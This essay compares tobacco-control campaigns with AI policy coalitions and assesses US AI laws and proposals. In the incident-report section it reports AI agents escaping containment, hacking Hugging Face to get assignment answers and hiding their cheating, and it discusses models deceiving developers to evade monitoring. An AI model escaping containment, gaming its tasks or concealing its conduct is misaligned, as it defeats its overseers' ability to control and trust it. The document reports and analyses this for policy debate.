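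That year the U.S. Surgeon General (1986) concluded that second-hand smoke causes disease, including lung cancer, in healthy non-smokers. According to the CDC, the federal public health agency, 11 of the 13 lung cancer studies then available found a higher risk, and six of those results were statistically significant. The report also concluded that separating smokers and non-smokers within the same air space reduces exposure but does not end it. Twenty years later a new Surgeon General's report put the extra risk at 20 to 30 per cent for lung cancer and 25 to 30 per cent for heart disease, MDedge reported. Hirayama was therefore right about the danger, though his figure for heavy smokers' wives was well above the later consensus.

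In 1974, seven years before Hirayama's study, 46 per cent of Americans already thought smoking was hazardous to non-smokers, and by 1987 the figure was 81 per cent. Nathanson thinks campaigners needed little new science because everyone knew by then that cigarettes killed smokers.

Children became central to the case in two ways. The 1986 report found more respiratory infections among children whose parents smoked. In 1988 the Surgeon General, C. Everett Koop, declared nicotine addictive and argued that most smokers start as teenagers and then become addicted. If so, campaigners could argue that many adult smokers, like bystanders, had never freely chosen the risk.

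### Flight attendants and smoke-free laws

From 1973, US airlines had to offer passengers no-smoking sections, but flight attendants still had to work in the smoking sections. Attendants and their unions joined health groups in lobbying Congress, which banned smoking on domestic flights of up to two hours from 1988 and on nearly all domestic flights from 1990. In 1991 a group of non-smoking attendants sued the tobacco companies, which settled in 1997 by paying $300 million for medical research.

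The attendants turned a complaint about comfort into a complaint about workplace safety, and the same reasoning applied to waiters and office staff. By 1995 all but ten states restricted smoking in state government workplaces, and all but twenty restricted it in restaurants. But the AFL-CIO opposed a federal rule on workplace smoke. One of its officials said that many of its members smoked and didn't think it was the government's business.

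Exposure to secondhand smoke fell as smoking declined and the rules spread. Between 1988–91 and 2001–02, Americans' levels of cotinine, a chemical the body makes from nicotine, dropped 70 per cent, according to the U.S. Surgeon General's *The Health Consequences of Involuntary Exposure to Tobacco Smoke*.

### One measure for both aims

The 1963 test ban protected children from fallout but let the arms race continue. Smoke-free rules cleared the air for non-smokers and also helped some smokers to quit. A smoker who has to go outside has fewer chances to smoke and more reason to stop, and one who has recently quit is tempted less often.

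Hopkins, Razi and colleagues (2010), in *Smokefree Policies to Reduce Tobacco Use*, reviewed the evidence. In 11 studies that followed tobacco users, the typical result was that the share who quit was 6.4 percentage points higher among those under a smoke-free policy. Another 21 studies measured the share of people who used tobacco:

| Studies | Median change (percentage points) | Range of the middle half of results |
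|---|---|---|
| All 21 | −3.4 | −6.3 to −1.4 |
| The 6 with stronger designs | −1.4 | −3.4 to +0.6 |
| The 15 with the weakest designs | −5.5 | −8.2 to −2.4 |

Studies with stronger designs deserve more trust. Many of the weaker studies compared workplaces at a single point in time. Employers with few smokers can ban smoking more easily, so some of the difference in smoking may have existed before the ban. Others compared one group before and after a ban, when smoking was falling anyway. Frazer, Callinan and colleagues (2016), in *Legislative smoking bans for reducing harms from secondhand smoke exposure*, found clear evidence that national bans reduce hospital admissions for acute heart disease, but inconsistent evidence that they reduce smoking.

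*Comparison of smoking prevalence in Canada before and after nicotine vaping* uses a computer model that assumes a full workplace ban cuts the number of smokers by 6 per cent. If 24 per cent of people smoke, that is a fall of 1.4 percentage points, the same as the median in the stronger studies. The assumed effect is a third smaller if workplaces allow smoking in ventilated areas, and two-thirds smaller if they allow it in common areas.

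Ventilated smoking rooms were tobacco's nearest equivalent to underground testing, because they were supposed to protect bystanders without requiring smokers to smoke less. The finding that separate sections do not remove the danger helped campaigners argue against them. From its first year, GASP also had a second aim, "to make smoking so unpopular that smokers would quit". Its members therefore had a reason to reject a remedy that did not reduce smoking, whereas many parents who feared fallout had no such reason to oppose underground tests.

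### How much of the decline came from the new argument

Fortune (2026), citing a federal survey, reported that about 42 per cent of American adults smoked in the mid-1960s and 9 per cent did in 2025, a fall of 33 percentage points. If workplace rules accounted for 1.4 to 3.4 of those points, they explain about 4 to 10 per cent of the decline. This estimate is rough because the studies mostly covered workers and the rules came in gradually.

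The new argument may also have worked outside the law, by making smokers feel unwelcome. In 1981 the economist Kenneth Warner analysed American cigarette consumption, allowing for taxes and health news, and concluded that the movement had created a non-smoking ethos that probably explained both the fall in smoking and the new laws. Nathanson finds this persuasive because non-smokers' groups were almost the only active campaigners in the 1970s. But an ethos is hard to measure, and Warner was largely using it to explain what taxes and health news did not.

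Smoking did not always fall as the rules spread. By the mid-1990s the adult rate had levelled off, and smoking among high-school seniors had been rising sharply since about 1992. Higher taxes, higher prices and public education campaigns also contributed to the long decline. The shift to arguing about harm to others very likely helped, but nobody can say how much.

Tobacco control also worked better for richer and better-educated people. The early activists were mostly well educated, and richer Californian counties adopted smoking rules first. In 1994 Americans who had not finished high school smoked at about the same rate as the highly educated had in 1966.

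### The settlement that split the movement

By 1997, 40 states were suing the tobacco companies for the cost of treating sick smokers, and in June the two sides announced a deal that needed Congress's approval. The companies would pay $368.5 billion over 25 years, restrict their advertising and commit to cutting youth smoking by 60 per cent within ten years, according to the Multinational Monitor, a magazine critical of the deal. A White House file from the Domestic Policy Council describes surcharges on the industry if underage smoking did not fall far enough. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) would regulate tobacco. In return, according to a hearing in the U.S. House of Representatives, the companies would get immunity from class actions and from punitive damages for past misconduct, and their yearly payouts would be capped.

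The deal set the interests of two groups of victims against each other. Children who had not started smoking stood to gain from the youth measures, while people already ill would lose some of their power to sue.

Matthew Myers of the National Center for Tobacco-Free Kids had joined the negotiations because he saw a rare chance to win reforms. Stanton Glantz, a medical professor in California, thought the deal was an industry ploy and preferred lawsuits and local action. Koop and the former FDA head David Kessler wanted a federal law but pushed for tougher terms. Protesters picketed Myers's office with "wanted" posters showing his photograph.

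A Senate committee voted 19 to 1 for a bill based on the deal, according to Publishers Weekly. Senators then made the bill more expensive for the companies and reduced their legal protection. They also added tax cuts and money to fight drug smuggling, according to the Congressional Research Service. The companies withdrew their support, and the bill died in June 1998.

Michael Pertschuk, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, argues in his book *Smoke in Their Eyes* that the movement's own leaders "blew the opportunity of a lifetime" (quoted in Washington Monthly, 2001). The magazine's reviewer, who had covered the dispute, agreed. Pertschuk is a friend of Myers and wrote partly to defend him. In a review of the same name, Shatenstein objects that Myers went to the first meeting in secret, so allies who felt betrayed had good reason not to follow him. Pertschuk also reports that the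 companies abandoned the bill once it no longer gave them what they wanted. Advocates who demanded tougher terms helped bring that about, but they could not have forced the companies to stay.

In November 1998 the tobacco companies settled with the states alone. According to California Healthline's *TOBACCO SETTLEMENT*, they agreed to stop marketing to children and got no immunity from lawsuits by others, but they avoided FDA regulation. The states spent much of the settlement money on potholes and budget gaps.

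The camps in this quarrel disagreed about what to concede for a partial win. Linking the harm to smokers with the harm to bystanders did not cause their disagreement, because they all accepted that smoking harms both groups.

### The 2009 Act and the dispute over vaping

In 2000 the Supreme Court ruled that the FDA had no authority over tobacco, and in 2009 Congress gave it that authority in the Family Smoking Prevention and Tobacco Control Act. Myers's group backed the law, as did Philip Morris, the market leader. Philip Morris's main rivals opposed it. Critics suspected that limits on advertising would protect the leading brand from competitors. The Act banned sweet and fruit flavours in cigarettes but exempted menthol, and it forbade the FDA to ban cigarettes outright or to cut their nicotine to zero.

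Both sides of the 1997 dispute can cite the Act. Congress authorized federal regulation without giving the companies immunity, as those who held out had hoped. But the law came twelve years later, and many teenagers started smoking in the meantime.

Electronic cigarettes then divided the field again. They heat a liquid containing nicotine and burn no tobacco. Supporters of harm reduction, or replacing a dangerous habit with a less dangerous one, want smokers to switch to them. In 2015 England's public health agency endorsed an estimate that vaping was about 95 per cent less harmful than smoking, though critics pointed out that the estimate came from expert opinion, not long-term studies. Many American groups worried more about teenagers. In 2019 more than a quarter of American high-school students had vaped in the past month. JUUL, one of the leading brands, later agreed to pay $462 million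 to six states and Washington, D.C., according to Truth Initiative's *The Master Settlement Agreement*.

Smoke-free rules had both protected bystanders and helped smokers, but campaigners found it much harder to do both with vaping. A ban on flavoured liquids may keep teenagers from starting but also lead some adults back to cigarettes. A link between two concerns can therefore hold for decades and then fail when a new product means that protecting one group harms the other. Older suspicions made the dispute over vaping worse, because campaigners had long resisted "safe cigarettes" as a halfway measure and low-tar brands had turned out to be no safer.

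### Cigarettes, guns and AI

To find out why tobacco campaigners achieved so much, Nathanson compares them with the American gun control movement, which also faced a rich opponent and a popular product. She finds differences in the evidence, the victims and the local organisation:

| | Smoking | Guns |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence of danger | Regular Surgeon General's reports backed by broad scientific agreement | Scholars disagreed, and 42% of Americans in 1993 thought a gun made a home safer |
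| Victims | Non-smokers everywhere, many of them well off and easy to recruit | Often young Black men in inner cities, whom a white, middle-class movement rarely recruited |
| Local organisation | Dozens of volunteer chapters with help from lung associations | Few groups, with interest rising after a shooting and then fading |
| Organised opposition | Smokers' rights groups that were thinly disguised fronts for the industry | The National Rifle Association, with a large and loyal membership |

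We cannot tell from two cases which of these differences mattered most. Nathanson also judges each movement by its own goals, which she admits favours the tobacco campaigners, because they agreed on theirs. Still, the local chapters help explain why the tobacco movement survived its defeats. When it lost in Congress or in a statewide vote, its members could go to a town council.

She worries about how the campaign changed later, as lawyers took over from volunteers. It turned from reducing smoking to punishing tobacco companies, even though smoking had fallen mainly because it became unpopular. The shift resembles mission dilution, except that the movement narrowed its focus to a new target instead of adding causes.

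AI campaigners lack much of what helped the tobacco movement. When GASP began, doctors had already established that cigarettes kill smokers, which made the newer claim about bystanders more credible. With AI, the present harms are better documented, while the risk of extinction is disputed. Evidence that chatbots harm children does little to show that a superintelligence would escape human control. Researchers also cannot repeat Hirayama's method, because there are no past cases of human extinction to count.

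The victims are also harder to recognise, though grieving parents are an exception. A diner could see the smoker at the next table, but a job applicant rejected by biased software may never find out.

Cigarettes had few defenders apart from the people who grew, made, sold or smoked them. AI is used by companies, hospitals, schools and armies, many of which would object to a limit that put them at a disadvantage. Smoke-free rules were a much milder restriction than a ban on sales, since smokers could still buy cigarettes and smoke outside. In surveys up to 1987, no more than 23 per cent of Americans supported banning cigarette sales, and the movement made most of its progress without a ban. A pause on AI would be closer to a sales ban, so the comparison with smoke-free rules holds only if a milder measure can also reduce both present-day harms and extinction risk. Tobacco campaigners also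 had half a century to reduce smoking, while some people who fear superintelligence expect it within a few years.

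## Which AI measures serve both concerns

A smoke-free rule protected bystanders and helped some smokers to quit because it limited one activity that was bad for both. An AI measure can serve both concerns in the same way if it limits something that contributes to a present harm and also to extinction risk. The measures that American legislators and towns have adopted or proposed do this to very different degrees. The table assumes that companies comply, and its last column is a judgement, since nobody can measure extinction risk directly:

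| Measure | Effect on present harms | Effect on extinction risk |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for companion chatbots (California's SB 243) | Protects some children and suicidal users | None directly |
| Developer liability | Compensates victims and makes carelessness expensive | Some, where small accidents share a cause with large ones |
| Safety frameworks and incident reports (California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act) | Little, apart from large-scale hacking | Small: governments learn more but cannot stop a model |
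| Independent audits (Illinois's SB 315) | Little | Small: someone checks that companies keep their promises |
| Local refusals of data centres | Spares one town | Very small if the project moves |
| National moratorium on data centres | Prevents new local damage | Moderate: computing power grows more slowly, but existing sites keep running |
| Ban on superintelligence and pause on advanced AI | Slows harms that need more capable models | Large, if governments can enforce it and other countries join |

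### Chatbots and children

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 243* (2025) covers companion chatbots, which are AI systems that can meet a user's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. As enacted, it sets no age limit. An operator must have a protocol to stop its chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and must refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also disclose that the chatbot is an AI, suggest a break at least every three hours, and take reasonable measures against sexual content. An operator that never learns its users' ages has few of these added duties. An earlier version of the bill required regular outside audits, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee, but the final law does not.

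A company can meet all of these duties with content filters and reminder messages while it trains a more powerful model. A strict age limit would protect more children, but the company could still train that model. These duties are the clearest case of a measure that gives people worried about extinction only part of what they want.

SB 243 might still help indirectly, because people injured by a violation can sue for their actual damages or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater.

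### Making developers pay for damage

Liability seems to serve every concern, because a company that expects to pay for damage will take more care whatever the damage is, but much depends on who can sue. The *TRUMP AMERICA AI Act Section-by-Section*, from Republican senator Marsha Blackburn's office, describes her proposal for a federal duty of care to prevent "foreseeable harm to users". Parents could use that duty if a chatbot harmed their child. But a firm whose servers an AI breaks into is not a user, and a catastrophe might also kill people who are not users.

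The threat of a lawsuit also weakens as the possible damage grows, because a company cannot pay more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $500 billion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk of causing $100 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company expects to pay at most $500 million, 200 times less. No lawsuit would be possible after human extinction.

Liability can therefore reduce extinction risk mainly by making companies pay for smaller accidents. If companies had to pay for the break-ins of 2026, they would have more reason to contain their models during tests, and better containment helps against both present-day harms and extinction risk. A lawsuit over a chatbot's advice to a teenager gives them much less reason to improve containment.

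### Published plans, incident reports and audits

The state laws aimed at the most powerful models have the opposite limitation from SB 243, because they cover catastrophes but not most present harms. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must also result from the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control. Lost jobs, biased hiring and a single child's suicide fall outside this definition.

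Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework explaining how they assess and reduce these risks. The framework has to cover models used only internally, including the risk that a model evades oversight. This matters for extinction risk because an AI could escape before its developer sold it. But each company chooses its own danger thresholds and can change them if it publishes a justification within 30 days, so a company can obey the law by following a weak framework.

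New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, copies most of this. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary, explains that developers must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. A new state office will receive the reports and can write further rules. Fines reach $1 million for a first violation, at most 0.2 per cent of a large developer's annual revenue. Unlike SB 243, the Act gives private citizens no right to sue.

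The break-ins of 2026 make it possible to check what incident reports would catch. SB 53 defines four kinds of critical safety incident:

1. Someone steals or tampers with a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and a person is injured or dies.
2. A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and a person is injured or dies.
4. A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

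Anthropic's four break-ins probably meet none of these definitions, since they injured nobody and Anthropic found no attempt at concealment. A case at OpenAI might count as the fourth kind, although OpenAI could dispute that it made a catastrophe more likely. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* reports that more than a thousand of the company's agents escaped containment during a safety exercise, hacked the AI firm Hugging Face to find answers to their assignment, and tried to hide their cheating. California's 15 days also begin only when the developer discovers the incident, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to discover this one, according to Sen. Bernie Sanders's office in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*.

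California's legislators narrowed the law on purpose. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee lists, among the changes to the bill, limiting some kinds of incident to those that "actually result in harm". That limit makes sense for most accidents, because regulators can learn from the first one and prevent the next. It works badly for extinction risk, because near misses are the only evidence that anyone could use in time.

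Illinois went further in July 2026 with SB 315, which requires large developers to hire an independent third party to audit their compliance every year from January 2028 (Skadden, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). An auditor can catch a company that skips a test it promised to run, but a compliance audit does not improve a poor test. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the three states have in effect set a national standard, because developers sell the same models everywhere.

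These laws help with extinction risk more by preparing for later regulation than by restricting AI now. Brookings' *What is California’s AI safety law* describes California's approach as starting with transparency and gathering the evidence that later regulation would need. These laws also offer little to a campaigner who wants to link the two concerns, because an illustrator who has lost her income gains nothing from a published framework.

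### What happens when a town refuses a data centre

Data centres seem to link the two concerns better, since the same building can raise a town's electricity bills and be used to train a dangerous model. Local campaigns against them also sometimes succeed. Understanding AI's *Bernie Sanders has a plan to stop the AI industry* cites an analysis by the news site Heatmap, which found that developers cancelled more than 25 projects in 2025 after local opposition. Those projects represented over $50 billion of spending, and about 40 per cent of contested projects were cancelled.

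In Howell Township, Michigan, which has about 8,000 residents, over a hundred people spoke against a billion-dollar data centre at a meeting that ran past two in the morning. Almost two-thirds of them mentioned water. The township paused data-centre development for six months, and the developer later withdrew.

Extinction risk depends on the total computing power that companies can use. Refusing a data centre can move the project, delay it or stop it for good. In Matthews, North Carolina, a developer withdrew a proposal and then pursued a similar one about a hundred miles north. Projects can also go abroad, and OpenAI has announced a one-gigawatt data centre in the United Arab Emirates. If companies are short of chips, a refusal changes only where the chips go, but if they are short of sites with enough electricity, chips may sit unused and repeated refusals can slow the whole industry.

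Even then, the delay is probably short. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta made roughly $400 billion of capital investments in 2025, much of it in data centres. The cancelled projects came to about an eighth of that. An eighth is likely to be an overestimate of the share lost, because developers spread a project's cost over several years and many other companies build data centres too. Suppose, generously, that refusals remove an eighth of planned capacity every year, that none of it moves elsewhere, and that capacity would otherwise double annually. If g is the yearly growth factor and f is the share removed, the delay in years is:

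delay = ln(1 / (1 − f)) / ln g

If refusals remove an eighth of planned capacity (f = 1/8) and capacity doubles every year (g = 2), companies reach any given level of computing power about ten weeks late. To delay them by a year, refusals would have to remove half of all planned capacity. Each refusal causes a longer delay when growth is slower, and a shorter one when companies build the cancelled projects elsewhere.

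So a local refusal helps the town but does almost nothing to reduce extinction risk. It may have political effects that the formula leaves out. Understanding AI counted 12 states where legislators had proposed temporary bans on new data centres, and a state ban is harder to avoid by moving to the next county. But many local campaigners may stop once their own site is safe, and factories that make servers and electrical equipment for data centres have met almost no opposition.

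### A national moratorium

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a nationwide moratorium on AI data centers in March 2026, which companies could not avoid by moving to another county. Sanders said the aim was to slow AI's advance, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Sanders pitches bill to block data centers* (2026). The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* would stop anyone from building or upgrading a site used to develop or run AI models at scale. It would also cover other sites above 20 megawatts if they have the dense power supply or liquid cooling that AI hardware tends to need. To discourage companies from moving abroad, it would ban exports of AI computing hardware to countries without comparable laws.

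The bill would slow the growth of computing power, unlike a single town's refusal. But it would leave existing data centres running, so companies could divert machines from serving customers to training new models. They could also find ways to train better models on the same machines. The bill does not define "upgrading", and its effect would depend heavily on whether replacing old chips with newer ones counts.

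Congress could lift the moratorium only by passing laws that meet a long list of conditions. The government would have to approve AI products before release and adopt policies to prevent job losses and share AI companies' wealth with the public. New data centres could not raise electricity bills, worsen climate change or take subsidies, and they would need local consent and union labour.

A farmer worried about his well and a researcher worried about superintelligence can both support a moratorium on construction for their own reasons. The bill bundles together the conditions for ending the moratorium, which gives people who dislike union labour rules or climate policy a reason to oppose the whole bill. Someone who fears extinction may not mind conditions that Congress will struggle to meet, because construction stays halted in the meantime. But a later Congress could lift the moratorium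 with an ordinary law, without meeting any of the conditions.

### A ban on superintelligence

Sanders took a different approach in September 2026, when he and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026) reports that he had put his plan for a public fund financed by AI companies into a separate bill in June. The summary by Sanders and Casar, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, has no measures on wages, children or water, so people can support the bill without having to accept a list of other causes.

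The bill would permanently ban any system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks, or that could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. It would also pause work on systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence is fully staffed and has set clear rules (Stan, 2026, *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*). After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison.

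This measure would reduce extinction risk more than any other in the table if it worked. But Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) explains that the ban extends to systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which include the ability to deceive humans or modify their own functions. The OpenAI agents had already tried to hide their cheating, so a strict reading might ban models that people use today. The pause could also end quickly if a government hostile to the law staffed the department and wrote weak rules. Other countries could continue development, though the bill would make an international ban a goal of American policy.

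The bill would do less about present harms. A pause would spare workers whose jobs only a more capable model could take, but companies could go on replacing people with the models they have. The 1963 nuclear test ban did the reverse, doing more about the present harm from fallout than about the future risk of war. Campaigners worried about jobs might still support the bill, since they often fear the next generation of AI more than the current one. Fortune gives the bill little chance of passing in a Republican Congress.

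Few of these measures do much for both concerns, and those that do are the hardest to pass. A coalition that wants quick results will therefore tend to choose laws that help only some of its members.

### One word with several meanings

In *Conflationary Alliances*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch describes groups that grow large because their members use the same word for different things. For example, people with different ideas of justice can all agree to fight for "justice". Members then have a reason to keep the word vague, because a precise definition would split the alliance. Critch suggests that "safety" may be such a word.

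His evidence comes from *Consciousness as a conflationary alliance term for intrinsically valued internal experiences*, in which he recalls asking about thirty people, mostly academics, what they meant by "consciousness". They described well over a dozen different things, and more than 80 per cent seemed surprised by the other answers. He took few notes and reported the results from memory. This is weak support for a general theory of alliances and no direct evidence about AI politics.

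The idea still fits some of the bills. The data-centre moratorium would end only after the government had the power to ensure that AI products are "safe and effective" and do not threaten working families, civil rights or "the future of humanity". A parent, a union official and someone who fears extinction could all support that condition. But an official with a limited budget and many products to review would have to decide which concern to put first, and the allies could then find that they had wanted different things.

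The incompletely theorised agreements that Stix and Maas proposed start from a specific policy, whereas people in what Critch calls a conflationary alliance agree on a word without having settled on a policy. Uniting such people in one campaign is risky if its slogan is "safe AI", and much less risky if the campaign demands that nobody train a model above a stated size. Critch is willing to build broad alliances as long as people openly acknowledge that they mean different things.

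Some people who work on extinction risk also object that the policies they think necessary, such as an international halt to training, are so drastic that officials will adopt them only if they understand the danger. Officials would need to understand that companies are trying to build something far more capable than any human, that nobody knows how to control such a system reliably, and that competition makes it hard for one company or country to stop alone. Listeners tend to picture a better chatbot instead. A speech about what chatbots do to teenagers may strengthen that picture, even if it makes the audience angrier at the companies.

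Hoes and Gilardi reported only the effects of extinction headlines, so they don't answer this objection. The objection applies less to harms with a clear path to the core problem, such as the break-ins of 2026.

### Whether anyone can steer a popular movement

Anton Leicht argues in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement* that campaigners who link the two concerns to attract a mass following will lose control of it. He thinks arguments about losing control of AI are too complicated to sustain a popular movement, so organisers will have to recruit people through fears about jobs, the environment and big technology companies. Those people will commit to a few simple demands. But the most useful AI policies keep changing as the technology does, and members of a movement often treat a change of demand as betrayal. His example of a demand that had already become unworkable is a training threshold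 of about 10²⁵ operations, which the Sanders and Casar bill uses a year later.

Members also have no way to see whether they are reducing extinction risk. Road safety campaigners, by contrast, could move from seat belts to speed limits because everyone could count road deaths. Some apparent victories, such as a company keeping its most powerful models for internal use, might even make things worse. Leicht expects causes with more visible results to take over, turning an AI safety movement into a general populist one.

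He also worries that politicians may dismiss public support for AI rules as astroturf, or fake grassroots activity, if they learn that wealthy donors organised it. Politicians give weight to this support because it seems spontaneous. His other worry is that opponents could use a protester's wildest statement to discredit the experts who negotiate laws.

Earlier movements partly support Leicht's view. SANE drifted from nuclear weapons to Vietnam, and politicians stripped the nuclear freeze of much of its content. But the freeze campaign kept a single demand for years while it drew in unions, churches and Republican voters, so a broad movement can keep its focus. Leicht cites the Brexit campaign, which united people with different motives behind one aim, but he thought AI safety had no aim of that size. A ban on superintelligence is arguably such an aim. The ban does not depend on which training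 methods are in use, although the details of enforcement do.

Leicht's alternative also involves some linking. He recommends narrow groups that each speak for one constituency, such as young people, workers or artists, and that help one another from one policy fight to the next. He cites Encode, a youth group that campaigned for laws against sexual images of children. Such groups would keep their own frames and members, much as the ranchers and peace groups did when they opposed the MX missile. Leicht objects mainly to putting all these causes into one organisation, and his arguments give much less reason to avoid a coalition.

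### The same companies and the same remedies

People who favour a broad coalition reply that both sides have the same opponent, the few companies that decide to build and release AI with little outside control. On this view, that is true whether the AI is a crude program that sends the wrong person to jail or a superintelligence that escapes, so people can disagree completely about how AI will cause harm and still agree to limit those companies' power. The two sides may also help each other in ways beyond adding supporters. Critics of present harms are good at exposing corporate hype, and warnings of extinction add urgency and direct attention to research as well as finished products.

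Opposing the same companies gives people worried about present-day harms and people worried about extinction a good reason to cooperate, but they may not need the same remedy. The companies can satisfy parents by adding filters and towns by building data centers elsewhere. If private power were the only problem, a government could solve it by taking over the companies and building superintelligence itself, but the extinction risk would remain. The argument for cooperation works best for measures that limit how powerful models can become, because a company cannot satisfy one group that way and carry on as before.

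A second reply is that small laws can grow, and the AI laws provide some evidence for this. New York set a shorter reporting deadline than California and created an office that can write rules, and Illinois then added audits. But all three laws already dealt with catastrophic risk, so they show that laws on that subject can become stricter, not that a law about children can grow into a limit on powerful models. Legislators removed the audits from SB 243, which does cover children, before it reached the governor.

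Advocates of linking therefore look to Britain's Online Safety Act. In November 2017 Molly Russell, a 14-year-old from London, took her own life after seeing large amounts of material about self-harm and suicide on Instagram and Pinterest. Her father, Ian, began to campaign for regulation. In 2022 a coroner concluded that online content had contributed to her death, and the Act became law in October 2023. By then it covered terrorism, child sexual abuse, pornography and fraudulent advertisements as well as material about self-harm, and it let the regulator, Ofcom, fine companies up to 10 per cent of their worldwide revenue. Ofcom later confirmed that the Act also applied to many AI chatbots.

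The example is weaker than it first appears, because the law did not start from Molly's case and spread outwards. The government had published a strategy for internet safety a month before she died, and terrorism and child abuse were among ministers' concerns from early on. Her death did become a powerful public argument for the law. In 2022 ministers also narrowed the law by dropping a duty on platforms to deal with material that was legal but harmful to adults, after critics warned that it would lead to censorship.

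Civil liberties groups object to the Act's age checks and to a power that could make companies scan encrypted messages. After the main rules on children took effect in July 2025, more than 500,000 people signed a petition to repeal the Act. Ian Russell, by contrast, complained that Ofcom was enforcing it too timidly and that Britain was going backwards on online safety. Both complaints should concern a campaigner who hopes to start with children and add larger aims later. Each addition can bring new opponents, and the people who inspired the law may feel that it has failed them.

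Whether a law's expansion helps reduce extinction risk depends more on what the law expands to cover than on how much it expands. The Act grew to cover more kinds of content and services, but it never limited how powerful a platform's software could become. A law on companion chatbots could likewise expand to more products and require stricter filters without ever affecting the training of new models. It might also come too late for people who expect superintelligence soon, since almost eight years passed between Molly Russell's death and the main protections for children.

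## The AI coalitions of 2023 to 2026

The extinction statement of 2023 drew its authority from AI scientists and the heads of AI companies. By 2026 the people campaigning for restraint included teachers' unions, evangelical leaders, bereaved parents and a former strategist to President Trump. They worked together in several alliances, which asked for very different things:

| Alliance | What it asked for | Who joined |
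|---|---|---|
| Campaign against preemption, 2025 | Removal of one clause from a budget bill | State officials of both parties, child-safety groups, consumer groups, AI safety groups |
| Superintelligence statement, October 2025 | A ban on superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and the public wants it | AI scientists, media figures, former officials, actors |
| Pro-Human AI Declaration, March 2026 | 33 principles | Unions, religious groups, parents' groups, AI safety groups |
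| Pro-Human Assembly, September 2026 | Stronger oversight, with each speaker proposing different means | Politicians of both parties, union and religious leaders, a former Anthropic researcher |
| Statement against Anthropic, November 2026 | Rejection of the company's claim to be safe | AI safety researchers, academics, people who want faster AI development |

### The fight over preemption

In spring 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state AI rules into President Trump's budget bill. The ban would have preempted state law, as Congress had done for cigarette warnings in 1965. The Markup's *State AI regulations safe after Senate strips moratorium from big beautiful bill* (2025) cites a count by Stanford researchers of 131 AI regulations enacted by 43 states since 2016. In the Senate, the Texas Republican Ted Cruz championed a version that made states choose between enforcing their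 AI laws and receiving federal broadband money.

The opponents had little else in common. They included 17 Republican governors, 40 state attorneys general, the conservative Heritage Foundation and the liberal Center for American Progress, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*. Public Citizen, a consumer group, also lists 260 state lawmakers, faith leaders, child-safety experts and more than 130 advocacy groups.

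State officials argued mainly from present harms. StateScoop reports that the lawmakers warned of dangers ranging from deepfake scams to algorithmic discrimination, while the attorneys general wrote of "known harms associated with AI". AI safety groups had another reason to object, because the ban would have blocked the catastrophic-risk laws that California and New York later adopted. Some opponents cared mostly about states' rights. All of these groups could oppose the ban without agreeing on which state laws were good.

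Cruz then offered some of the ban's opponents a concession. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, feared that the ban would undermine state laws on children's online safety and privacy. Inside Privacy's *Senate nixes state AI enforcement moratorium for now* reports that she and Cruz agreed to shorten it to five years and exempt certain state laws. If the exemptions had satisfied the child-safety groups, the remaining opponents might have lost.

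But critics thought that, despite the exemptions, the ban would still reach any state rule that put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI systems, according to PBS's *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states*. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, said the compromise "does nothing to protect kids or consumers", as IAPP's *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law as compromise falls through* reports. Blackburn abandoned the deal and joined Cantwell in proposing to remove the whole clause. On 1 July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to do so.

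That margin makes the coalition look stronger than it was. Cruz himself voted to remove the ban once his deal had collapsed. Thom Tillis, the only senator who voted to keep it, opposed the entire budget bill. Governors and attorneys general also have influence that campaigners lack, so the vote is weak evidence of what advocacy groups could achieve alone. The failed compromise is more informative, because it shows a coalition can stay together when offered a partial win that looks unreliable. An exemption that reliably protected children's laws would have been a harder test.

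### A single demand about superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had published the pause letter, released a short statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that the work could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. The preamble listed fears ranging from economic obsolescence and lost freedoms to human extinction, so people could sign for different reasons.

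A later press release from the Institute, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026), names some of the first signers. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio signed, as did Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice. So did five Nobel laureates, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the former Irish president Mary Robinson.

The conditions for ending the ban helped make this possible. Someone who expects scientists to solve the safety problem can support the ban as a delay, while someone who thinks superintelligence can never be safe can support it as permanent. They would disagree if a government ever had to decide whether the conditions had been met, but until then they share a demand much more specific than "safe AI".

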